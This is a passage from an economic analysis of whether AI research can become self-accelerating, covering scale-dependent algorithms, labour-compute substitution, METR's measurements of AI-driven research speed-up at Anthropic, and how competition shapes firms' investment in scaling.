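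Some evidence suggests that Gundlach and colleagues understate the role of scale. They assume that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, are twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at any size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found efficiency gains of 7 and 20 times that increased with compute. Training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which led to much of the recent progress in reasoning, also seems to work poorly on small models, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes.

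Because of scale dependence, the rate of progress also depends on the baseline model. If a firm trains ever larger mixture-of-experts models without inventing anything new, the models' efficiency grows by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays constant relative to an ordinary Transformer if the gain over the Transformer is always twofold, as Gundlach and colleagues assume.

### Do firms find what they look for?

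Firms may have found methods that need a lot of compute because they expected to have a lot of compute. Suppose a firm has the staff to develop only one of two methods. The first halves the compute needed for any training run. The second saves nothing at today's scale but would save 90 percent in a run 100 times as large. A firm whose compute grows 4.5 times a year will reach that scale in about three years, so it has good reason to choose the second method. If it expected no more compute, it would choose the first.

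The prices and quantities that firms expect influence which technologies they develop, which economists call directed technical change. Cunningham and colleagues suggest it as an explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' findings. A firm with little compute has no incentive to look for an algorithm that works only in enormous training runs, and couldn't test one if it found one. If compute stopped growing, firms might turn to methods that get more out of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Research could then stay productive even though the historical record suggests it would stall.

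This argument probably explains only part of the pattern. Academics and small companies have always had reasons to look for methods that save compute at small scale, yet the gain there was only about 20-fold in 11 years. Ho thinks large gains at fixed compute are probably hard to find, because otherwise someone would have found them. But academics have far smaller budgets than the leading firms, and no leading firm has yet spent years working with a fixed amount of compute, so nobody has tested what one could do under that limit.

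Forethought points out that scale dependence could make a software explosion either less or more likely. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than analysts thought, which suggests slower progress in future. But larger computers may make new kinds of algorithms worth discovering. If compute stopped growing only after another huge expansion, researchers might have many such algorithms left to find. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a related possibility. If better algorithms make the line relating capability to compute steeper, a firm with a large budget gains more from the same innovation.

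The possible change of direction matters most for policies that limit compute. If most algorithmic gains depend on scale, a cap on training runs would slow algorithmic progress as well as scaling, so it would work better than its designers expect. But over time it would also encourage firms to look for ways around it. A forecast with a fixed r leaves out both effects.

### Can researchers make up for missing experiments?

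Suppose AI systems increase the supply of research labour tenfold while experimental compute stays the same. The extra researchers might design better experiments and learn more from small ones, or they might spend their time waiting for chips. The outcome depends on σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. If each accounts for half of research costs at first, research effort rises 4.6-fold when σ is 2.58, 2.9-fold when it is 0.89, and not at all when it is zero.

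Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what σ implies for a software loop on fixed chips once AI can do all the work of human researchers. If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates when r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research costs must exceed 1, so r must be above 2 when that share is one half. If σ is below 1, effort eventually hits a ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers. But in the example above, a σ of 0.89 puts the ceiling at about 270 times the initial effort, which leaves room for a long period of acceleration.

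Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from firms' choices. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a firm that can easily substitute compute for researchers will use much more compute per employee. They compared these ratios at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one firm in one year.

They measured compute in two ways. In the baseline, they counted calculations, which became far cheaper relative to pay while firms used far more of them per employee. That makes compute and researchers look like good substitutes. In the alternative, they counted how many frontier-size training runs a firm's research compute was enough for. Because frontier models kept growing, each run became more expensive even relative to pay, yet firms didn't replace experiments with people. That makes compute and researchers look like complements.

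| Sample or method | σ, counting calculations | σ, counting frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

σ cannot be negative in the model, but the main estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whitfill and Wu describe their alternative tests as giving similar results to the main ones. This is true of the right-hand column, but calculating compute prices differently lowers the baseline estimate from above the threshold of 1 to 0.89.

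The data don't show which way of measuring compute is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for that year, in which 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. The level of the ratio doesn't affect σ, but any change in it over time does. A constant ratio also implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments a firm could run never changed, which is one of the things the alternative was supposed to measure. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. Their headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of their wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

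An experiment would be more convincing than more data of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI firms give teams random amounts of staff and compute. They also propose a cheaper option, which is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Higher pay or more research?

A firm can double its spending on researchers without getting any more research, because experienced AI researchers are scarce and firms bid for the same people. In 1998, the economist Austan Goolsbee found that much of the US government's research funding went into higher pay for scientists and engineers, and that studies that ignored this could overstate the effect of research policy by 30 to 50 percent. Competition for AI researchers has been much fiercer. In June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered members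 of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. When a researcher changes employers for a bonus like that, the industry spends more, but its research effort stays about the same.

Analysts can correct for this by dividing spending by an index of input prices, but no existing index suits AI research, where pay rises while the price of a calculation usually falls. Suppose a firm spends a third of its research budget on staff and the rest on compute. Its headcount doubles and pay goes up by half. Its spending on compute quadruples, which is how fast Anthropic's total compute spending is growing, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If algorithmic efficiency triples, the analyst gets the following results:

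| Measure of research effort | Growth in a year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, with no correction for prices | 3.7 times | 0.85 |
| Corrected, if a unit of compute gets 30 percent cheaper | 4.0 times | 0.79 |
| Corrected, if a unit of compute gets 10 percent dearer | 3.0 times | 1.01 |

As in the tripled-budget example, the direction of the error depends on whether compute is getting cheaper or dearer.

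Duplicated work creates a similar gap between what firms pay for and what they learn. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs at any one time. If rival AI firms secretly run the same experiments, some of their effort produces nothing new. A constant wasted share doesn't affect r, because useful effort grows as fast as total effort. If the share rises as more firms enter, measured r falls even though ideas are no harder to find.

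### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Similar questions have reopened the debate about Bloom and colleagues' findings. Growth per unit of research effort could have fallen because ideas have become harder to find, because firms get less growth for other reasons, or because the average researcher has changed.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose on average, and the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady. But the part of firms' growth not explained by patents declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

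Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since changes in the law can affect how many patents firms file. But if Fort and colleagues are right, economists have partly blamed research for problems that arise elsewhere in the economy. Similarly, an AI firm could find better algorithms as fast as ever while each one adds less to its revenue. That would weaken the economic loop but not the technological one. The parallel is limited, because analysts measure algorithmic progress by the training compute it saves, and a drop in sales wouldn't lower that measure.

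*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. The share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s, mainly because many more people go to college. If the most able people were already researchers, the newcomers lowered the average. Ekerdt and Wu inferred ability from earnings and used people who change jobs to learn about those near the margin between research and other work. Researchers who leave for other work earn less than those who stay, which suggests that the marginal researcher is less able than the average one.

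Ekerdt and Wu (2026) also have more direct evidence. They show in a supplement that test scores fell among younger scientists and engineers but not among other workers. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also had far fewer citations per year of patenting than those who started in the 1980s, even after allowing for general trends. This could reflect falling ability, but it could also mean newcomers now have to learn more before they can contribute.

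A fall in average ability means that effective research effort grew more slowly than the number of researchers, so each unit of effort achieved more than Bloom and colleagues thought. The decline should also stop once the share of workers in research stops rising. Correcting for it raises predicted long-run growth, and therefore r, by a factor of 1.85. This would raise the value that Davidson and colleagues use for general research from 0.32 to about 0.59. Fully automating general research would then contribute 0.99 instead of 0.53 to their condition for explosive growth, almost enough to reach the threshold of 1 on its own.

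The effect on r for AI algorithms is probably much smaller. If an AI firm triples its staff and their average ability falls by 10 percent, human research effort grows 2.7-fold instead of threefold. If staff account for a third of research spending and the other inputs triple, r rises only from 1 to 1.03. Average ability might not fall at all, since high pay also attracts talented people from other fields. And if AI systems take over more of the research, firms can expand by running more copies of their best system, which are all equally able.

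## How strongly does AI now raise the productivity of AI research?

More copies of an AI system add to research effort only if the system can do useful research. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop between algorithms and capabilities is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. They base this on a rough estimate of how much research effort has risen with each improvement in AI capabilities, which they compare with the rise that such acceleration would require. They also think the loop is getting stronger.

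### The 15 percent threshold

Their test multiplies the return to research, the effect of better algorithms on capabilities, and the effect of better capabilities on research effort. The product has to exceed 1, and they set the return to research at 1. For the effect of algorithms they use 6.5, which means that a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. There is almost no direct evidence for the effect of capabilities on research effort, so they solve for the value that brings the product to exactly 1:

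1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Gaining one index point through better algorithms takes about 15 percent more efficiency, which takes about 15 percent more research effort if the return to research is 1. For each improvement to lead to another of the same size, an AI system that scores one point higher must therefore raise research effort by about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have to get about 15 percent more research done just by switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

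To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released it in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in spring 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If that fourfold gain is spread evenly over the 16 points, each point adds about 9 percent (ln(4)/16).

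At 9 percent, the loop has a strength of about 0.56. An outside improvement worth one index point eventually leads to another 0.56 points, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. The loop more than doubles the effect of the original improvement, but it can't by itself keep progress accelerating.

### Other plausible inputs

The conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on numbers that nobody knows well. The table applies the same formula to other inputs. Cunningham and colleagues report only the 15 percent threshold and the 9 percent return, and the other figures are new calculations.

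| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth of research effort per year | Threshold per index point | Loop strength if AI makes research 4 times as productive | Loop strength if AI makes research twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15 percent | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7 percent | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| 10 times | 5 times | 11 percent | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23 percent | 0.38 | 0.19 |

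Anson Ho's best guess is that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples each year, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent. The reported fourfold gain would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. It would also be enough if algorithms improved about sevenfold a year. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put the threshold below 15 percent.

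Faster growth in effort can reverse the conclusion again. With algorithmic progress of 10 times a year, the loop is too weak if effort grows more than about 3.7 times a year. Effort may well have grown that fast recently, since firms have started using AI agents for research, but they don't publish the figures.

An overstated productivity gain would matter just as much. Even with the 7 percent threshold, the loop is too weak if the true gain over the 16 points was less than 3.2-fold. Even an accurate estimate from the staff could be too high for this purpose, because it describes their own work, while research effort also includes experiments that take as long as before. If labor has a weight of 0.55 in research effort, making it four times as productive raises effort only 2.1-fold, which is close to the value in the last column.

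### What studies of researchers have found

People can misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a trial that randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and experts predicted 38 to 39 percent. According to a summary on the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, the developers took 19 percent longer with AI.

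The trial is weak evidence about today's agents because it used tools from early 2025. But Cunningham and colleagues start their calculation in the same period, so the trial supports their assumption that AI gave little or no benefit at first. If AI initially slowed Anthropic's staff as much as it slowed the developers in the trial, the return per index point would rise only from 9 to about 10 percent.

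Repeating the trial has become harder. METR redesigned its second study in February 2026 because wider use of AI was causing selection effects. For example, developers who gain the most from AI may refuse to work without it, and a trial that leaves them out will underestimate the average gain.

Survey results are harder to interpret, though surveys are easier to run. Technical workers in METR's 2026 survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over 16 index points, that gain would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from the system card that the company published with Claude Mythos Preview. In the same document, 4 of 18 respondents thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

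METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

Even a perfectly calibrated researcher could give several estimates of how much AI raises their productivity, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose an analysis used to take ten hours and now takes one. A researcher who would have done it anyway saves nine hours. A researcher who thought it was worth only two hours of work would have skipped it before, but now does it in one. For the second researcher, the gain is tenfold measured by time on the task, but only twofold measured by value.

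The same problem affects counts of code. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what this implies for research productivity, although others at METR disagree with the result. Suppose coding used to take half of researchers' time, and every project needs fixed amounts of code and other work. Then even instant coding could only double the number of projects and the amount of code. An eightfold increase means AI has also sped up the other work, or staff now write code for ideas they would once have dropped. In the second case, research productivity has risen much less than eightfold.

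In an Anthropic study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

### Agents working alone

Another approach is to give AI agents a research problem and compare their results with what people achieve on the same budget. METR (2026) proposes measuring the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and agents achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

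METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. An earlier analysis by METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors, who cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in under two years. Interviews with two prolific contributors implied that each further 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

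METR then ran agents on the problem six times, starting from a record set in March 2026. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. After more than $10,000 of spending, the estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. A horizon of $3,000 corresponds to a speed-up of only about 1.2 percent.

Even if an agent beats a person at a budget of $1,000, running it ten times would not give a firm ten times the gain. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. Agents quickly pick the apples they can reach, so a second agent of the same kind finds those branches empty. People pick more slowly but can reach higher branches.

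These results matter for another loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the inference loop. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run AI systems, so a firm can run more AI researchers on the same chips to look for still better algorithms. This could push the total above the threshold even if the core loop falls short. But if extra agents stop finding improvements after a few thousand dollars of spending, the inference loop contributes very little.

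The study has limits that could make agents look worse than they are. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup used them inefficiently, although fixing this probably wouldn't change the horizons much. The study also didn't test people working with agents, who might do better than either alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the newest models could change the results. On the other hand, the contest has a clear goal and results that are easy to check, which should favor agents more than much of the research at AI firms does.

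### The speed-up at Anthropic

The newest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews with employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

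The published argument that AI is raising the productivity of AI research relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

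The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check either judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had been more cautious in public, announcing in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator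 in the private version of the same report.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use METR's estimate to revise the AI Futures Project's forecasts of AI progress. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as before, a gain equal to about 80 percent of a 90 percent speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up this large by November 2026 was less than 4 percent even in their most aggressive model.

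A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress requires a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates what doubling the pace of progress would require. If algorithms supplied half to two thirds of past growth in effective compute and must now supply all of the acceleration, they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

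Algorithmic research needs both labor and experiments. If they matter equally and experimental compute stays on its old path, labor productivity has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for October 2026 is therefore about tenfold. This is close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff have informally reported, though METR's own research gives reason to be wary of such reports.

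These numbers allow a rough check on the 9 percent return. Suppose AI gave Anthropic's researchers no benefit in October 2025 and a tenfold productivity gain a year later, when Anthropic's index had risen 29 points. If those points are comparable with Epoch AI's, labor productivity rose by about 8 percent per point. With labor counting for half of research effort, effort rose by about 4 percent per point. The speed-up at Anthropic is large partly because capabilities rose quickly, so it doesn't imply an unusually high return per point.

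However, the return could have risen during the year. If it started at zero and rose steadily, it would have reached twice the average by the end of the year, or about 8 percent per point for research effort. That is well below 15 percent but slightly above the 7 percent threshold. Lifland and colleagues also conclude that each index point has recently added more to research productivity than the one before. The loop could therefore be close to the threshold now even if it was too weak for most of the year.

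### Productivity as a choice

These calculations treat the gain from AI as a property of a firm's models, but it also depends on how much research the firm decides to give them. Cunningham and colleagues account for this with a second estimate of the return per index point, which treats one point as equivalent to having 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. Multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives the increase in research effort.

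If a firm spends 5 percent of its research budget on running AI researchers, one more index point raises research effort by only 0.75 to 1.5 percent. To reach the 15 percent threshold, the firm would have to spend half of that budget on AI researchers under the 30 percent estimate, and all of it under the 15 percent estimate. The gap between these results and the survey-based 9 percent shows how uncertain both methods are. The estimate of 15 to 30 percent combines two studies of older models, and spending shares are unreliable in a chip shortage.

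The share can change quickly. At OpenAI, the share of research compute devoted to coding inference rose a hundredfold in six months. If the share of spending rose by the same factor, so would the return per index point, even with no change in what each model could do.

How much research a firm automates depends on the price of compute. Suppose an agent uses $300 of compute to do an analysis that takes a researcher three hours at $150 an hour. The firm saves $150 by automating it. If chip rents double, the agent costs $600, and the firm gives the work back to the researcher. A firm that owns its chips faces the same choice, because it could use them to serve paying customers instead. Rising demand for AI can therefore reduce the automation of research by making compute more expensive. This weakens the technological loop, even though the added revenue strengthens the economic loop.

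More productive researchers have more ideas to test, which also gives their company a reason to buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this affects AI's share of the speed-up at Anthropic, using a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, labor would have to become 7.4 times as productive to triple the pace of progress. If research compute grows in step with labor productivity, each has to rise only threefold. Tadepalli concludes that AI's direct contribution then accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

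Whether to count the extra compute as part of AI's contribution depends on the question. If Anthropic bought it because AI had made its researchers more productive, then in a model with endogenous investment AI caused the whole speed-up, and METR's larger share is a reasonable description. But the test for self-sustaining acceleration holds compute fixed, so only the direct contribution counts. The same is true for a government considering a cap on research compute. Tadepalli's result makes such a cap look more effective.

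### Narrow and broad capabilities

The technological loop needs only AI that is good at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability and distinguish it from the broad capabilities that make AI useful in the rest of the economy. Progress in the narrow capability can accelerate while the broad capabilities lag, for instance because training data are scarce for tasks whose results are hard to check.

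For broad capabilities to accelerate too, the loop must be strong enough to offset any weakening in the link from algorithms to those capabilities. Suppose a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises yearly discoveries by 1.1 percent, so algorithms improve faster and faster. If each 1 percent gain also reduces the effect of further gains on broad capabilities by 0.3 percent, the total is 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8. Because this is below 1, the growth of broad capabilities keeps slowing.

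METR's finding of a doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, so it is better evidence of narrow than of broad acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also considers it unclear how well the result applies to more complex work. Better benchmarks may not settle this soon, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

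The distinction also affects the economic loops, because customers pay for broad capabilities and a narrow acceleration might bring in little extra revenue to spend on chips and data. Software development is an important exception, since it is easy to check and earns AI firms a lot of money. Narrow progress could also spread. For example, an AI system that only optimizes benchmarks might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help most where data are scarce.

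## Does competition make AI firms invest more or less in scaling?

Competition can lead AI firms to invest either more or less in scaling. A firm can take customers from close rivals by pulling ahead and may lose its own by falling behind, so it has a reason to spend more. But if it has to share its market, or expects a rival to overtake it within months, it earns less from any given improvement, which weakens its incentive to invest.

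Competition doesn't change the technical return to compute, which is the capability a firm gains by using more of it. If doubling training compute adds 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, it does so however many rivals the firm has. Competition can change the private return, which is the extra profit those points bring. Suppose the doubling costs $1 billion and would bring a firm without rivals $1.5 billion. If competition cuts that to $0.8 billion, the firm stops scaling even though the scaling law is the same. A modeller can therefore fix the exponent of the scaling law and still let investment respond to rivalry. A firm's decision to stop scaling also isn't proof that more compute has stopped improving capabilities.

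### A firm without rivals

In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) work out how much a monopolist should spend on training. The firm chooses the size of its model, the amount of training data and the number of tokens to sell. Each customer buys only if the model's quality exceeds their own threshold, so a better model can sell for a higher price. A larger model also costs more to train and run.

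When compute gets cheaper, a firm needs less money to train the same model, but it also wants a better model because each improvement costs less. Hao and Merrill prove upper limits on the best training budget given both effects. If a dollar buys twice as many calculations, the limit doubles when customers' willingness to pay rises with the logarithm of quality, and increases about 3.6-fold when it rises in proportion to quality.

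The actual response is weaker. Solving their profit equation for a firm whose running costs are small relative to its prices shows that the budget barely changes in the logarithmic case, so the firm gets about twice the compute. In the proportional case, the budget rises by about a third. If the firm has run out of training data, cheaper compute halves the budget, because a larger model would be useless without more data. The economic model has no time dimension, so it leaves out the possibility that firms expecting efficiency gains will wait for cheaper chips.

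Hao and Merrill compare their limits with fivefold yearly growth in training compute and conclude that such growth maximises profit only if willingness to pay rises almost in proportion to quality. Their comparison treats growth in compute as growth in spending. Since they assume that hardware gets 37 percent more efficient each year, spending would grow only about 3.6-fold. Their conclusion still holds, because in the direct solution even 3.6-fold growth requires willingness to pay to rise nearly in proportion to quality. Fear of rivals could also explain spending that looks excessive for a monopolist, but Hao and Merrill leave competition to future work.

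### Sharing the market

In *Power Couple?*, Gui and Dai (2026) study how AI development interacts with investment in renewable energy. Their main model has one AI developer. An extension has two, who choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. A given capability requires the same compute in both versions, but Gui and Dai argue that competition can lower the private return to capability, because each developer serves only part of the market and revenue rises more slowly when both scale up.

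Their pricing formula lets us calculate the effect. Suppose that, without competition, one developer's model would earn $10 billion a year and another's would earn $5 billion. When they compete, they earn $6.5 billion and $0.8 billion. The table shows what each developer would gain from making its model 10 percent more valuable to customers.

| Who improves | Whose revenue | Gain without a rival | Gain with a rival |
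|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger developer only | Stronger developer | $1.0 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Weaker developer only | Weaker developer | $0.5 billion | $0.02 billion |
| Both | Stronger developer | $1.0 billion | $0.65 billion |

If both developers improve their models, the stronger one gains a third less than a monopolist would. If only the stronger one improves, it gains slightly more than a monopolist would, because its model becomes less like its rival's and the two compete less on price. The weaker developer gains almost nothing from a small improvement, because the models become more alike and both developers have to charge less. Sharing a market therefore discourages investment by developers that are behind or expect rivals to keep pace, but not by a leader that expects to pull away.

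The effect of competition on scaling also depends on the size of the market. Gui and Dai couldn't solve the choice of capabilities analytically, so they simulated it. In their simulations, competition restrains scaling in markets of intermediate size. In a small market only one developer survives, and in a large one both developers choose the highest capability available. In one of their calibrated cases, both do so once the market value of a frontier model exceeds $170.5 billion.

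### Racing to be first

Economists began to model such rivalry as a patent race. In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, several firms compete for one prize. Each spends money at the start, which buys it a certain chance per year of making the discovery, and whoever succeeds first takes everything. A firm's expected profit is

prize × own success rate / (own rate + rivals' rate + discount rate) − spending

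A rival makes a firm's spending less likely to pay off, but it also makes delay riskier, because the rival may win the prize first. The table shows the net effect on spending if the success rate grows with the square root of spending and the discount rate is 10 percent. The large prize is 12 times the small one, and spending is relative to what a single firm would spend on the same prize.

| Number of firms | Small prize: spending per firm | Small prize: expected wait | Large prize: spending per firm | Large prize: expected wait |
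|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 years | 100 | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 88 | 5.3 years | 131 | 1.5 years |
| 3 | 73 | 3.9 years | 112 | 1.0 years |
| 4 | 61 | 3.2 years | 95 | 0.9 years |

With the small prize, each additional firm lowers spending per firm. With the large prize, the first rival raises spending per firm by 31 percent, and further rivals lower it again. Adding firms increases total spending and speeds up discovery with either prize. Anyone forecasting the technology's progress should therefore look at the industry's total spending, which can rise even when each firm spends less.

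Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980), in *Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity*, considered research that lowers a firm's production costs. A firm that sells a million units gains $1 million by saving a dollar per unit, but half as much if it splits that market evenly with a rival. Each firm therefore does less research as the number of firms rises. They also pointed out that the number of firms is itself an outcome. If research is expensive relative to the market, only a few firms can survive, so a link between concentration and research doesn't prove that one causes the other. The same caution applies to AI, where high training costs limit how many firms can compete at the frontier.

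Sah and Stiglitz argue in *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry* that the number of firms may not affect how much research an industry does. Suppose each firm can run several research projects, and price competition wipes out the profit if two firms succeed. An extra project is then profitable only if all the others fail, regardless of who runs them. The industry therefore runs the same total number of projects whether it has two firms or ten.

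The best-known evidence comes from Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*. They compared British industries between 1973 and 1994, measuring competition by profit margins and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition, so the graph is an upside-down U.

Their explanation depends on how close together the firms are. Two firms with equally good technology earn little if they compete fiercely, so each has a strong reason to get ahead. A firm that is far behind can at best catch up, and fierce competition makes catching up less profitable. When competition is weak, evenly matched firms have little reason to get ahead, so many industries stay evenly matched, and more competition encourages them to innovate. When competition is already fierce, one of the matched firms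 soon gets ahead. Most industries then have a leader and a laggard, and more competition mainly discourages the laggard from innovating.

The study is a limited guide to AI spending. Patents measure successful research rather than the money firms put into it, and few of the industries needed up-front investment close to that of a frontier training run.

### How close are the leading AI firms?

Whether rivalry encourages AI firms to invest should therefore depend partly on the gaps between them, which have narrowed. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) studied 422 models from 59 organisations on LM Arena, a ranking in which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

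| Gap to the leading model | Change from July 2024 to September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 10th-ranked model | down 53 percent |
| 20th-ranked model | down 61 percent |
| 50th-ranked model | down 66 percent |

The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold, so the crowding isn't only due to developers having several similar models. Developers improved most in the categories, such as mathematics or coding, where they were furthest behind their best rival. A gap that was 10 points larger went with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release.

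Aghion and colleagues' reasoning implies that firms this close together should be eager to pull ahead. But customers have also spread across more developers. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many firms' models, the effective number of AI developers that customers use, which gives more weight to those with larger shares, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Each AI developer has more rivals to outcompete and, on average, a smaller share of the market to fund the effort.

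Developers have also kept some distinct strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic's models, for instance, did relatively poorly in the English category throughout the period, while models from Cohere, a smaller developer, did relatively well in creative writing. Such differences should reduce price competition and leave more profit to pay for scaling, though the differences have recently become smaller.

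Raman and colleagues don't claim that competition caused the convergence. Votes may become less informative as models improve, if people can no longer tell two excellent answers apart. Laggards can also close a gap cheaply by copying leaders, so their progress doesn't prove that they invested more.

### How quickly a model loses its market

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that profits from scaling don't last. It uses archived web pages to reconstruct weekly sales on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026, and combines them with prices and benchmark scores. A model version doesn't wear out, and its developer rarely changes its price, so if its share of revenue falls, customers have almost certainly found something better.

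They define a frontier version as one whose capability is in the top tenth of those available when it enters the market. They measure its revenue share from the fourth week after launch, when many customers have had time to adopt it. The median frontier version lost half of its share within 12 weeks, three quarters within 20 weeks and about 96 percent within a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80 percent of the platform's paid revenue in early 2025. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks after Anthropic released its next version, while rivals were also releasing strong models.

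These figures measure shares of a fast-growing market. OpenRouter's revenue rose about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8 percent less than in its fourth week. But OpenRouter grew unusually fast. If the market had grown only as fast as the total revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent.

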